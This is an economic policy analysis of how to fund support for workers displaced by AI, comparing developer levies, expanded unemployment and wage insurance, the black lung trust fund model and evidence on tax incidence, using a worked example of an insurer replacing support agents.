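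Gordon and Patel describe the same conflict as a choice between slowing AI and raising money. A tax that greatly reduced AI use would leave little to tax. Brookings' *Future tax policy* sees a further drawback in taxes on computing power, which it compares to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Casar accepts that his tax might slow adoption and considers this partly a benefit because it would give workers more time to adapt.

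Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, wherever it comes from. Casar objects to relying on ordinary corporate taxes because corporate profits may have little to do with AI, and because AI companies may not make profits until long after their customers have laid people off. Taxing revenue avoids that delay, but this supports taxing developers early rather than permanently, and general taxation can also raise money before they are profitable.

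### Who would receive the money

None of the five proposals gives a displaced worker a right to a payment. Weinberg's comes closest, because he wants a law that keeps the money out of the general budget and reserves it for supporting displaced workers. He mentions longer unemployment benefits during retraining as one possible use. But a later Congress could change the law. And until Congress chose a benefit, the insurer's agents could not claim anything from the fund.

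Wyden thinks directly helping people harmed by AI should be a priority, but the staff asked the public for advice on how to use the revenue. Salinas would spend the electricity tax revenue on public lands, housing, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup. Casar's programme would pay organisations to create jobs. A dismissed agent could apply for one, but so could other job seekers, and many of the jobs might be far from the closed call centre.

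Sanders has moved away from targeted help. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report he commissioned from the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, called for a robot tax on large corporations to benefit workers harmed by AI. The 2026 bill would instead pay for health care, education, housing and direct payments to the whole population. A support agent who lost $31,500 a year would receive the same direct payment as a software engineer whose salary had doubled.

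Amodei has also moved towards general payments. He has said that the 3% levy could be "redistributed in some way" (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). In June 2026 he called for taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*, 2026).

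In a policy framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed investment accounts for every American that could hold shares in AI companies. The company acknowledges that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. It also recommends wage insurance, but says the government would pay for it.

Congress could also spend the revenue from a developer levy on all displaced workers, whether or not AI caused their job loss. But Americans lose about 20 million jobs a year to layoffs and discharges, so even if a 10% levy raised $21 billion, it would provide only about $1,000 per lost job.

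## Paying from general taxation

General taxation can raise far more than a levy on AI sales. Helping 1 million displaced workers at the spending per person of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would cost $21 billion, or 0.4% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal 2025. The government can also borrow when claims rise and revenue falls. In fiscal 2010, when unemployment was close to 10%, spending on unemployment benefits reached about $160 billion. A 3% levy would raise that much only if AI sales exceeded $5 trillion.

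Taxpayers can pay for all the help displaced workers receive, or they can pay only when the companies responsible can't. Most American plans published in 2026 take the first approach, though some have employers pay part of the cost.

### Higher unemployment benefits

The main Democratic plan in Congress is the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Ron Wyden released with three other senators in October 2026. Most of it would help people regardless of why they lost their jobs. The draft would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) by 2028. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of average pay in the worker's best recent quarter. States could still cap the benefit, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

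The number of weeks would rise with unemployment, and benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The table compares the most that a support agent earning $45,000 could collect with the estimated long-term loss from a layoff, which is $63,000 in good times and $126,000 when unemployment is above 8%.

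| | Weekly benefit | Weeks | Total | Share of estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's current rules, at their least generous | $275 | 12 | $3,300 | 5% |
| Half pay in a typical state | $433 | 26 | $11,250 | 18% |
| Wyden's bill, low unemployment | $649 | 26 | $16,875 | 27% |
| Wyden's bill, unemployment at 8.5% | $649 | 52 | $33,750 | 27% |

Doubling the weeks of benefits only keeps pace with the larger losses workers face in a bad labour market. The difference from current law is also smaller in a slump than it appears in the table, because an existing federal programme can already add 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high.

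The bill would add Transition Wages, up to 26 more weeks of support for people who retrain. This part of the bill covers only workers displaced by technological change. If Transition Wages paid the same weekly amount, the agent could collect another $16,875, which would bring the total in good times to just over half of the estimated loss.

A jobseeker's allowance would cover people outside the ordinary system, including gig workers. Equitable Growth, a Washington research centre, says that system excludes contractors, the self-employed and almost all entry-level workers. People who might have filled the insurer's 50 empty posts could qualify for the allowance if its final rules covered new graduates.

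Taxpayers would bear only part of the cost of Wyden's plan. Higher minimum benefits would raise the state taxes on employers that finance ordinary UI, and the insurer would repay part of its agents' benefits through experience rating. Under the bill, the federal government would pay the full cost of extended benefits, which it now normally splits equally with the states. Wyden has also drafted a tax on data centre operators, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says it is meant to fund worker assistance. But the tax is in a separate bill, so Congress could approve the benefits without it.

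Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Republicans controlled the Senate when Wyden released them, and the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to start again.

*AI Disruption Plan*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, also calls for a national minimum benefit and wider eligibility. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends repairing unemployment insurance before creating anything new. It notes that industrial robots lowered employment between 1990 and 2007 but caused no mass unemployment, because most people found other work. Better unemployment insurance would help whether AI follows the same pattern or does much more damage.

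### Insurance for lower wages

Unemployment insurance stops when a worker takes a new job, even if the job pays much less. Robert Litan, an economist who has long promoted wage insurance, addresses the wider transition in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026), which offers a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. His earlier proposals show how this kind of insurance can work.

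Under the plan in Brookings' *Wage insurance* (2016), the government would pay half of a worker's lost earnings, up to $200 a week. According to a Brookings release (2016), payments would start only when the worker took a job and would end two years after the layoff. A small addition to the federal unemployment tax on employers would fund the payments.

An agent whose pay fell from $45,000 to $35,000 would receive about $9,200 in total if they found the new job in two months, and $7,500 if they found it in six. The fixed end date therefore rewards a quick return to work, but it also gives the least to people who search longest, who may have lost the most.

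Brookings' plan *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* estimated in 2005 that similar insurance would cost about $3.5 billion a year for all permanently displaced full-time workers. That is about $6 billion in today's money, or less than $40 for each American payroll job. The estimate assumed an ordinary rate of displacement. Another million workers like the agent, each back in work after six months, would add $7.5 billion.

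Equitable Growth also argues for going beyond unemployment insurance. Its *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that workers need a long enough record of earnings to qualify and that states decide how long benefits last. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which the centre published in November 2026, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delay. Writing for the centre in March, Leibenluft had proposed that spending on such help should match the scale of the disruption, that the help should arrive quickly, and that workers should decide what to do next.

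### Plans tied to the unemployment rate

Anthropic's June 2026 framework groups its policies into tiers by how severe unemployment becomes. At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance, grants for training linked to particular employers, and tax credits for companies that move staff to substantially different work instead of dismissing them. At about 10%, it would automatically extend unemployment insurance in every state and make monthly payments to people who had used up their benefits. New entrants to the workforce who had searched for some time without finding work could also receive these payments. The third tier covers a world in which most people no longer earn an income from work.

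Anthropic warns that some early measures could become harmful later. Wage insurance, for example, helps only people who find another job, so it would strengthen the link between work and income when a government might need to loosen it. Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement in the second tier, if they applied to every firm. As a model developer, it has an interest in having taxpayers fund wage insurance, though its chief executive has supported taxes on AI companies.

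The economist Ioana Marinescu proposes a similar progression in *Resilient by Design*. "AI Adjustment Insurance" would extend unemployment benefits and provide retraining and wage insurance to workers displaced by AI. A separate "Digital Dividend" would pay everyone a small sum from a tax on the digital sector, and the government could raise it if jobs became permanently scarce. The dividend's payment system and source of revenue would be in place before a crisis, whereas Anthropic's later tiers would have to start during one.

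The unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger for help. It was 4.1% in October 2026, so neither Wyden's 52 weeks nor Anthropic's second tier would apply, even though white-collar employment was about 1.5 million below its earlier trend. Displaced agents who took worse jobs would also count as employed. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of national income as well, but doesn't give levels at which those measures should trigger help.

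A trigger also works only if states can deliver the money. During the pandemic, many states took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments, partly because their computer systems were old.

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, oppose any expansion of these programmes, arguing that earlier efforts did little for workers, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle. Their first claim fits the older evaluations of TAA better than the recent ones, which found gains for workers. Their concern about idleness has some support in Sweden, where extra severance kept people out of work for longer. But Anthropic cites research showing that longer benefits did little to discourage job searches during the Great Recession and the pandemic, when jobs were scarce for at least part of the time. The evidence therefore supports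 long benefits more in a slump than in a labour market like that of late 2026.

### The European fund

The European Union has already removed the cause test from its European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. The fund, created in 2006, first helped workers displaced by changes in world trade and later covered those displaced by the financial crisis. Since 2021 it has covered any large restructuring, including one caused by automation. A member state can usually apply when a company, its suppliers and the firms that depend on it together shed at least 200 workers in four months. The fund pays 60% to 85% of the cost of training, job-search help and temporary allowances, and the member state pays the rest.

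The insurer's 100 agents would fall below that threshold, and the 50 empty posts would not count towards it. The size rule therefore excludes people the old cause test might have admitted.

The fund has stayed small, committing roughly €700 million by 2024 to help about 170,000 workers since 2007, or about €4,100 each. It has covered about 10,000 workers a year across the EU, whereas TAA approvals covered about 130,000 a year in the mid-2000s. The European Commission's evaluation of the 2014–2020 period found that about 60% of participants had returned to work, but without a comparison group, this does not show how many did so because of the fund.

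The European Court of Auditors reported in 2013 that a third of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund's money had paid for income support that national governments would have provided anyway. Approval took an average of 41 weeks, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree to each payment. Removing the requirement to show what caused the job losses did not make the fund fast or large. In 2024 EU governments cut its annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices, after years of applications far below the limit. At the fund's past cost per person, €30 million would help about 7,000 workers.

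### Promises that depend on the next vote

Another risk of relying on public money is that support for workers can depend on politics, as the history of TAA shows. Congress usually improved the programme when a president needed votes for a trade deal, and let it shrink otherwise. Its origins were also political. In 1954 a government commission rejected a union leader's proposal for adjustment assistance by 16 votes to 1, but John F. Kennedy took up the idea, which helped him win organised labour's endorsement in the 1960 election.

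| Year | What happened to TAA | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Congress created it | Kennedy's push to cut tariffs |
| 1974 | Congress loosened the test and raised benefits | New "fast-track" procedure for trade deals |
| 1981 | Congress cut allowances | Reagan's budget cuts |
| 1993 | Congress added workers whose plants moved to Mexico or Canada | North American Free Trade Agreement |
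| 2002 | Congress added health insurance credits and makers of components | Renewal of trade negotiating powers |
| 2009 | Congress added service workers and expanded wage insurance | Recession and Chinese imports |
| 2015 | Congress restored the wider rules, which had lapsed | Another renewal of trade negotiating powers |
| 2022 | New approvals ended | No trade deal needing votes |

The 2009 expansion lapsed in early 2011, returned that autumn alongside trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama, and lapsed again at the end of 2013. It returned in 2015 and lapsed for good in 2021, a year before the whole programme closed to new workers. Some of these gaps were shorter than a training course, which made planning difficult for the states that ran the programme.

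President Biden asked Congress to renew TAA, but it did not. Leibenluft reports that by March 2026 the programme served only workers approved before the lapse, and the second Trump administration had proposed closing it completely.

An AI programme that needed regular renewal could be even weaker than Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Supporters of TAA could bargain for it when Congress voted on trade deals, but companies can install an AI service without a vote in Congress. Supporters of an AI programme would have to find another bill that the industry wanted, such as one limiting state regulation of AI. Leibenluft warns against using help for workers as a bargaining chip in this way, because the programme then lasts only as long as the bargain.

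Unemployment insurance has been more durable. Congress created it in 1935 without an end date, gave it its own taxes and allowed states to borrow from the federal government when their funds ran out. California borrowed heavily during the pandemic and still owed about $20 billion in 2025, but it continued to pay benefits. If a state does not repay its loan, federal law raises the tax on its employers by another $21 per worker each year, without a new vote in Congress.

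Making a benefit permanent protects it better against abolition than against cuts. About a dozen states have cut the maximum duration of unemployment benefits below 26 weeks, most of them after the recession of 2007–2009 emptied their unemployment funds. Wyden's federal minimum would reverse those cuts, and automatic triggers would extend benefits in recessions without Congress having to vote on emergency extensions each time.

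### A shrinking tax base

Permanent funding still depends on the tax base. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that AI could undermine public finances by moving income from wages, which governments tax heavily, to capital, which they tax more lightly. The United States is exposed to this risk because individual income and payroll taxes supply most federal revenue, while the corporate income tax supplies less than a tenth.

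An unmarried worker earning $45,000 in 2026 accounts for about $3,200 in federal income tax and $6,900 in payroll taxes, counting the employer's half. If AI turned the whole salary into company profit, the 21% corporate tax would raise $9,450, slightly less than the $10,100 collected on the salary. But deductions and credits let many companies pay less. The Government Accountability Office found that large profitable corporations paid an average rate of 9% in 2018. At that rate the government would collect about $4,000, losing about $6,000 a year just as the worker began claiming benefits. Taxes on dividends and capital gains would recover some of the loss, though often years later.

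For the whole economy, let s be the share of income that goes to labour, t the average tax rate on that income and u the rate on all other income. Tax revenue as a share of total income is then

ts + u(1 − s).

Suppose labour income is taxed at 25% and capital income at 15%. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 40%, revenue would fall from 21% to 19% of income. Total income would have to grow by about 10.5% to raise as much revenue as before. AI could well produce that much growth, and automation does raise total revenue in the model of Rebelo and colleagues. But the cost of supporting displaced workers would probably rise too, so keeping revenue level would not be enough.

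Taxes on employment are the most exposed to displacement by AI. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that social insurance relies on broad participation to stay solvent, and displacement removes contributors while adding claimants. An insurance company that cut 150 jobs would stop paying federal unemployment tax on those jobs, and that tax would have financed Litan's 2016 plan.

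Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely more on taxing consumption as labour's share falls. A consumption tax would collect money when the owners of AI companies spent their gains, whether the AI came from a domestic or a foreign developer. Korinek and Lockwood think taxes on capital or on AI systems themselves may eventually be necessary if those systems come to use much of the economy's output.

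A shrinking wage base is a long-term risk, since American employers were still adding jobs in late 2026. It is a reason not to fund a permanent promise of compensation from payroll taxes alone. Congress could back the promise with general revenue and change the taxes later, but it would then have to raise taxes on other people or borrow each time the wage base shrank.

### Black lung benefits

The federal black lung programme uses public money as a last resort. It provides monthly payments and medical care to coal miners disabled by lung disease from their work, and payments to their survivors. The last coal company to employ a miner for at least a year usually has to pay. If officials can't find such a company, or if it can't pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays with money from a tax on coal. When the tax brings in too little, the fund borrows from the Treasury.

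Under this arrangement, the employer pays first, then the industry, then taxpayers. Congress created the benefits in 1969, and the federal government paid the first claims from general revenue. Coal companies then became responsible for newer claims. In 1978 Congress set up the trust fund, partly to cover miners who had left the industry before 1970 and whose benefits could not fairly be charged to any current employer.

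The fund also pays miners while a company contests a claim that officials have approved, and recovers the money if the company loses. An AI scheme could do the same, paying displaced workers at once and settling with the employer afterwards.

Coal companies pay $1.10 per ton from underground mines and 55 cents per ton from surface mines, up to 4.4% of the sale price. Even this tax depended on repeated votes. The rates fell by more than half in 2019, rose back to their former level in 2020 and fell again in 2022, before Congress made the higher rates permanent later that year.

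The coal tax has never been enough to support the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which has borrowed in most years since 1979. Because the Treasury charges interest, the fund has often borrowed to repay older loans. Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of its debt in 2008, which moved that cost to taxpayers, but the debt has since grown back to roughly $6 billion. American coal production fell by more than half between 2008 and 2024, so a debt that came largely from earlier decades had to be repaid from a tax on fewer tons. GAO warned in 2018 that the debt could exceed $15 billion by 2050.

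### How bankruptcy moves the cost

Coal companies must buy insurance for their black lung claims or get the Department of Labor's permission to cover the claims themselves. An insurer still pays if the company it covers fails, but when a self-insured company fails, the fund has only the security the department required in advance. GAO reported in 2020 on three self-insured companies that went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016.

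| Company | Security held by the department | Estimated benefits passed to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million |
| Total | $27.4 million | $865 million |

The security covered about 3% of the cost. The fund was already in debt, so the rest fell first on other coal companies through the tax and then on the Treasury. Patriot's case also shows how a company can move its obligations before it fails. Peabody Energy created Patriot as a separate company in 2007 and transferred to it mines and large obligations to retired miners.

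In a rule finalised in December 2024, the department required self-insured companies to post security for all the benefits they expected to owe.

Suppose a similar law made the insurer responsible for its 100 agents' estimated losses of $63,000 each, or $6.3 million. If it posted security at the same 3% and then went bankrupt, the government would have about $200,000. A fund financed by a developer levy could pay the remaining $6.1 million, with Treasury loans if the levy fell short. The levy would start with an advantage over the coal tax because AI sales are growing while coal production is shrinking.

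Two differences make the coal model harder to copy. Doctors can examine a miner's lungs, but no comparable test shows that AI ended a job, so the employer and the fund would have more to dispute. Private insurance would also be harder to buy, because an employer decides when to dismiss its staff, whereas a coal company does not decide when a miner falls ill. An insurer that covered the full cost of layoffs would leave its customers free to automate at its expense, so it would probably refuse to sell such a policy or charge nearly the full cost in advance. Security deposits, or a shared fund that charged firms according to their past layoffs, would have to replace private insurance.

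## Who ends up bearing the cost

Coal companies send the black lung tax to the Treasury, but some of the money may come from power stations that pay more for coal or from miners who earn less. The cost of any charge for displaced workers can be passed on in the same way, so it seldom falls only on the group named in the law. A levy on AI sales, a charge on layoffs and a general tax could each raise $3 million, enough to help 150 people at $20,000 each, but each would leave a different group of people poorer.

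### How buyers and sellers split a tax

In a competitive market, the side that can more easily change how much it buys or sells bears less of a tax. Economists measure this responsiveness with elasticities. The elasticity of demand, D, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, S, is the percentage by which sellers cut their output when the price they receive falls by 1%.

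Suppose developers sell 1 million units of AI service to deploying firms at $100 each, or $100 million in total, and Congress imposes a 3% levy, about $3 a unit. Let b be the number of dollars by which the buyers' price rises. The developers then receive 3 − b dollars less. Because the original price was $100, each dollar is also 1% of the price. Buyers therefore cut their purchases by D × b per cent, and developers cut their output by S × (3 − b) per cent. The two cuts must match, so

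D × b = S × (3 − b).

Rearranging gives the buyers' share of the tax:

b/3 = S/(S + D).

If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1.5, deploying firms bear 3/4.5, or two thirds, of the levy. They pay $102 a unit and developers keep $99. Sales fall by 3%, so the levy raises about $2.9 million instead of $3 million and helps 145 people instead of 150. Deploying firms and developers together also lose about $45,000, which nobody receives, on the 30,000 units they no longer trade.

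The formula does not depend on who legally pays the tax. Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review, proposes taxing the AI tokens that a firm uses, whereas Casar's bill would tax the developer. If the rate and the taxed sales were the same, the result would be the same. Under Rajan's version, a deploying firm would pay the developer $99 and the government $3, for a total of $102, the same total as under a developer tax.

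The elasticities matter much more, and they change with circumstances. The table applies the same $3 levy to four hypothetical markets.

| Market | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Deploying firms' share | Fall in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 3 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.0% |
| Developers are short of chips and sell all they can produce | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.1% |
| Buyers can switch to untaxed open-weight models | 3 | 6 | 33% | 6.0% |
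| Investors have had years to move their money elsewhere | 10 | 1.5 | 87% | 3.9% |

A levy could therefore fall mainly on developers at first and on their customers later, without any change in the law. Being able to switch to an untaxed model protects buyers, but it also shrinks the fund. In the third market the levy raises about $2.8 million.

Deploying firms may also pass on some of their share of the cost. If all insurers face the cost and can pass on 80% of it, policyholders pay $1.6 million of the insurers' $2 million. The developers' $1 million could come from shareholders, staff who get smaller pay rises, or chip suppliers and data centre landlords who have to accept lower prices.

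### Developers with market power

The formula assumes that no seller can set its own price, but a developer with a much better model than its rivals can, and it chooses the most profitable price.

A percentage levy on revenue may then have little effect on the price. If serving another customer cost the developer nothing, it would choose the price that maximised its revenue. That price would also maximise the 97% of revenue left after a 3% levy, so the developer would leave it unchanged and bear the whole levy. Serving customers does cost money, mostly for computing, and a 3% levy has the same effect on the price as a 3.1% increase in those costs.

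How much of that increase reaches buyers depends on how they respond to higher prices. Suppose a unit that sells for $100 costs $40 to serve. If each extra dollar on the price loses the developer the same number of sales, a single seller raises its price by half of any increase in its costs. Here that is about 62 cents, so buyers bear about a fifth of the levy. But if the demand elasticity is 1.5 at every price, the most profitable price is always three times the cost of service. The price then rises by the same 3.1% as the costs, and buyers bear the entire levy. The developer still loses money because it sells fewer units.

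The form of the levy also affects who bears it. A fixed charge per unit, like the per-token charge Mark Cuban suggested, adds to the cost of each sale. If the charge were $3, the single seller would raise its price by $1.50 in the straight-line case and by $9, three times the charge, in the other. Lawmakers who want developers to bear the cost therefore have a reason to tax a percentage of revenue, as Amodei suggested, instead of charging a fixed amount per token.

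The AI market lies somewhere between one dominant seller and perfect competition, and nobody can yet observe how a levy would affect its prices because none of the federal proposals has become law. Simulations do not answer the question either. Wossnig holds the profits of AI's owners at about an eighth of national output and shows that they could double if developers gained pricing power as the market concentrated. However, Wossnig assumes these margins rather than measuring them, and the simulation does not estimate how much of a levy customers would pay.

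Falling prices don't show who would bear a levy, since they can reflect cheaper computing as well as competition. They also make pass-through harder to detect. At the 200-fold yearly fall that Friedman cites, the price of a token would drop by about 1.4% a day, so a 3% levy passed on in full would offset about two days of the decline. To measure pass-through, researchers would need to compare customers who faced the levy with similar customers who did not.

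Virginia may provide an early test of who bears a tax on data centres. Faivre and Cen report that its lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But data centres in other states do not owe it, so Virginia's operators would struggle to raise prices. Their owners would probably bear more of the tax than they would under a national one.

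### How employers can recover a charge from wages

A charge of $20,000 on each of 150 layoffs would raise the same $3 million. Here the employer is the buyer of labour and its workers are the sellers. The formula gives the workers' share as D/(S + D), where D measures how readily employers cut jobs when labour costs rise and S measures how readily people leave work when pay falls. Most people need a job, so S is usually small. If D is 1 and S is 0.25, workers bear 80% of an ordinary payroll tax through lower wages.

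The economist Lawrence Summers pointed out in 1989 that a benefit employers must provide differs from a tax, because workers get something for it. They will accept lower pay in return, and the more they value the benefit, the smaller the damage to employment. Let v be the value workers place on each dollar the benefit costs. If wages fall by a fraction w of the cost, the employer's labour costs rise by 1 − w and the workers are worse off by w − v. Setting the cut in jobs equal to the cut in the number of people willing to work gives D(1 − w) = S(w − v), or

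w = (D + vS)/(S + D).

With the same elasticities, wages fall by 80% of the benefit's cost if workers place no value on it and by 90% if they value it at half its cost. If they value it at its full cost, they pay for all of it through lower wages, and no jobs disappear.

Workers have a reason to accept a slightly lower wage for a job with guaranteed severance. A layoff tax that goes into a public fund gives them no such reason if the fund helps every displaced worker, whichever firm they worked for. The tax should therefore lower wages somewhat less than severance of the same size and eliminate more jobs.

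Suppose employers hire 1,500 agents and expect to replace one in ten of them with AI. If the law requires a $20,000 severance payment to each agent replaced, the expected cost of each new agent rises by $2,000. If the agents stay for two years and their pay falls enough to cover the whole cost, each earns $1,000 a year less, or about 2% of a $45,000 salary. Together the 1,500 agents give up $3 million, which goes to the 150 who lose their jobs. The law then works as compulsory insurance that the agents fund through lower pay, even though employers make the severance payments.

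When employers agreed the pay of agents hired before the law passed, they didn't expect the charge. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so at first the firm's owners bear the cost of these agents' severance. Most people AI displaces in the next few years will be in this group. The cost would shift to workers gradually as new recruits replaced existing staff.

Edward Lazear, a labour economist, took this reasoning further in 1990 and showed that a firm and its workers could in theory cancel out the effect of a severance law. The new agent would in effect lend the insurer $20,000 by accepting lower pay at the start. The insurer would later repay the money as a bonus if it kept the agent, or as severance if it didn't. Dismissal would then cost the insurer nothing extra, so it would hire and fire as it did before the law.

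Few support agents could afford such a loan, and Lazear's own data suggested that severance laws did affect employment. Using 29 years of data from 22 rich countries, he estimated that requiring three months' pay for workers with ten years' service reduced the share of the population in work by about one percentage point. In *Severance Pay Mandates*, Parsons (2011) reports that later research found much smaller effects on layoffs and employment. He thinks this is unsurprising, since many American firms voluntarily offer severance as generous as other rich countries require.

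### What happened to wages and jobs

Studies of American and Chilean employers support the idea that workers pay for charges that fall on a whole market. Most American employers must carry workers' compensation, which insures against workplace injuries. Jonathan Gruber and Alan Krueger studied its rising cost in accident-prone work such as trucking and carpentry. They found that about 85% of the increase came out of wages, with no clear loss of jobs. Workers in these industries had good reason to value the insurance, as Summers's argument requires. Gruber later studied Chile, where payroll taxes fell by an average of 25 percentage points over six years in the 1980s after the government privatised pensions. Manufacturing wages rose by about the full amount of the tax cut, and employment did not change.

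Unemployment insurance taxes give a different result, because experience rating gives each employer its own rate. Washington State charged every employer the same rate from 1972 to 1984, then had to introduce individual rates in 1985. Some employers' maximum bill per worker rose that year from about $400 to $540, while others' fell to $250. Patricia Anderson and Bruce Meyer found that workers bore most of the part of the tax shared by a whole industry, but much less of the part specific to their own employer. In one version of their estimates, workers bore about 95 cents of each dollar of the shared part and 51 cents of each dollar of the employer-specific part, with wide margins of error.

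Washington's workers also lost out in a less visible way. Employers now had a reason to dispute claims, and the rate at which the state refused claims based on why the job had ended rose by at least half.

Later studies found even less effect on wages and more on jobs. Guo (2023), in *Payroll Tax Incidence*, compared nine states that raised their maximum unemployment taxes sharply after the recession of 2007–2009 with eight that barely changed them. She studied firms with a history of heavy layoffs, which were likely to be paying the top rate. Each extra $100 of tax per worker reduced a firm's employment growth by 0.43 percentage points over the year, while its workers' pay hardly changed. Employment growth fell because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more, and the loss was greatest among workers under 25 and those on low pay.

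An early version of the Florida study of these taxes, Johnston's *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (2017), measures the fall in hiring by comparing firms on either side of the point where the state's tax rate stops rising. A one-percentage-point increase in a firm's rate reduced its hiring by 2.8% and its employment by 1.5%, while wages stayed the same. The tax applied to only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay in most of the years studied, so the increase cost the firm only about $70 a worker. Johnston attributes the large response to a shortage of cash, because the tax rises just after a firm goes through bad times, and the effect was stronger in the recession and in industries with little money in reserve.

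If a government raised $3 million by adding $300 to the tax on each of 10,000 workers at firms like those in Guo's study, the money would help 150 people, but the firms would end the year with about 130 fewer jobs than they would have had without the tax. Johnston's estimate would put the loss at around 600 jobs. Both figures overstate the damage to the whole economy, because competitors that escaped the tax would hire some of those workers. An insurer saving millions by using AI is also unlikely to be short of cash, so it may cut fewer jobs. The estimates are a reason for caution about collecting the charge from struggling firms as a tax on the workers they keep.

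Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden lowered the payroll tax that employers paid for young workers from about 32% to 15.5% of wages. Saez, Schoefer and Seim (2019), in *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing*, found no increase in young workers' pay relative to that of slightly older colleagues who did not qualify for the lower rate. Instead, the young workers' employment rate rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

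Firms that employed many young people shared the savings from the tax cut with workers of all ages. Wages for workers too old to qualify grew 2.6% more at these firms than at similar firms with fewer young staff, close to the 2.4% that the tax cut saved on labour costs. Sales, investment and profits grew too. Saez and colleagues suggest that firms avoid paying workers differently for the same kind of work just because the tax rules differ. A charge aimed at call-centre jobs might similarly reduce pay rises in the claims department.

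The Swedish and American results seem to conflict, since firms passed changes in their own tax on to workers in Sweden but not in Florida. The direction of the change may explain part of the difference. Firms readily raise wages but rarely cut them, so a new charge is more likely to reduce hiring than wages at first. The Swedish tax cut was also meant to be permanent, whereas an American firm's unemployment tax rate changes every year.

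Evidence on dismissal costs fits the distinction between new and existing staff. In *Who pays for it?*, Leonardi and Pica (2012) find that Italy's 1990 law on dismissals at small firms reduced average wages by only 0.1% to 0.4%. Existing employees' wages did not fall, but people who changed jobs during the reform started on lower pay. In the 2013 published version, Leonardi and Pica report larger reductions for young manual workers, people on low wages and those in regions with few jobs. They conclude that employers recover dismissal costs most easily from the workers with the least power to refuse.

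### Charging one firm or the whole market

A firm has trouble passing on a charge that its rivals don't owe, because its customers and workers can go elsewhere. Suppose insurers' supply elasticity is 2. If the government charges a fee on every policy from every insurer, customers can avoid it only by buying less insurance, so their demand elasticity might be 0.5. They would bear 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%, of the fee. If only one insurer owes the fee, its customers can switch to a rival, so the demand elasticity it faces might be 20. Its customers would bear 2/(2 + 20), or about 9%, of the fee.

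This gives lawmakers some control over who pays. New Jersey's severance law charges only employers that carry out large layoffs, so the owners of those firms probably bear most of the cost until the firms hire new staff. The Swedish job security councils charge almost every employer in their sector the same percentage of payroll. If wages absorbed 85% of such a contribution, as they did for workers' compensation, agents would bear about $115 of the $135 a year that the insurer pays for each of them. They might still think help in finding another job is worth that much.

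Part of a layoff charge can shift from firms to their customers as automation spreads. If insurers must pay $20,000 for each agent they replace with AI, the first to automate pays out of savings that its rivals do not have. Once every insurer has automated and paid the same charge, competition will push premiums down towards the lower costs. If insurers expect the charge and set their prices accordingly, premiums will fall by less than they would have without it, so policyholders will bear part of the charge even though their premiums never rise.

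### The same $3 million from general taxation

A general tax that raised $3 million would cost about two cents per income tax return. If the money came from existing taxes in their present proportions, roughly half would come from individual income tax and a third from payroll taxes.

The income tax portion, about $1.5 million, would fall mainly on people with high incomes. The top 1% of taxpayers pay about 40% of federal income tax, so they would pay about $600,000 of it. The payroll tax portion, about $1 million, would come largely from workers, most of whom have nothing to do with AI. As Saez and colleagues note, official American statistics assume that workers bear the employer's half of payroll taxes as well as their own. Some shareholders of AI companies would pay very little, because the United States taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them.

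Congress could target the tax more precisely by taxing only high earners. It cannot target a levy on AI sales or a charge on layoffs in this way, because their cost reaches people through prices and wages. If Congress borrowed the $3 million instead, later taxpayers would pay, including some who were too young to work when AI displaced the agents.

### What the choice of payer still changes

Even if deploying firms, workers or customers may end up bearing the cost whoever is legally required to pay, the choice of legal payer still matters because it can affect the payer's decisions, when the money arrives and the risk of default.

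| | Levy on AI sales | Layoff charge | General tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it discourages | Using AI, including uses that help workers | Dismissing staff and, later, hiring them | Earning or investing more, slightly |
| When the money arrives | As firms use AI, often before any layoffs | At the layoff or in the years after it | Whenever Congress needs it, through borrowing |
| Who loses if the payer goes bankrupt | Future applicants to the fund | Workers still owed severance | Nobody directly |

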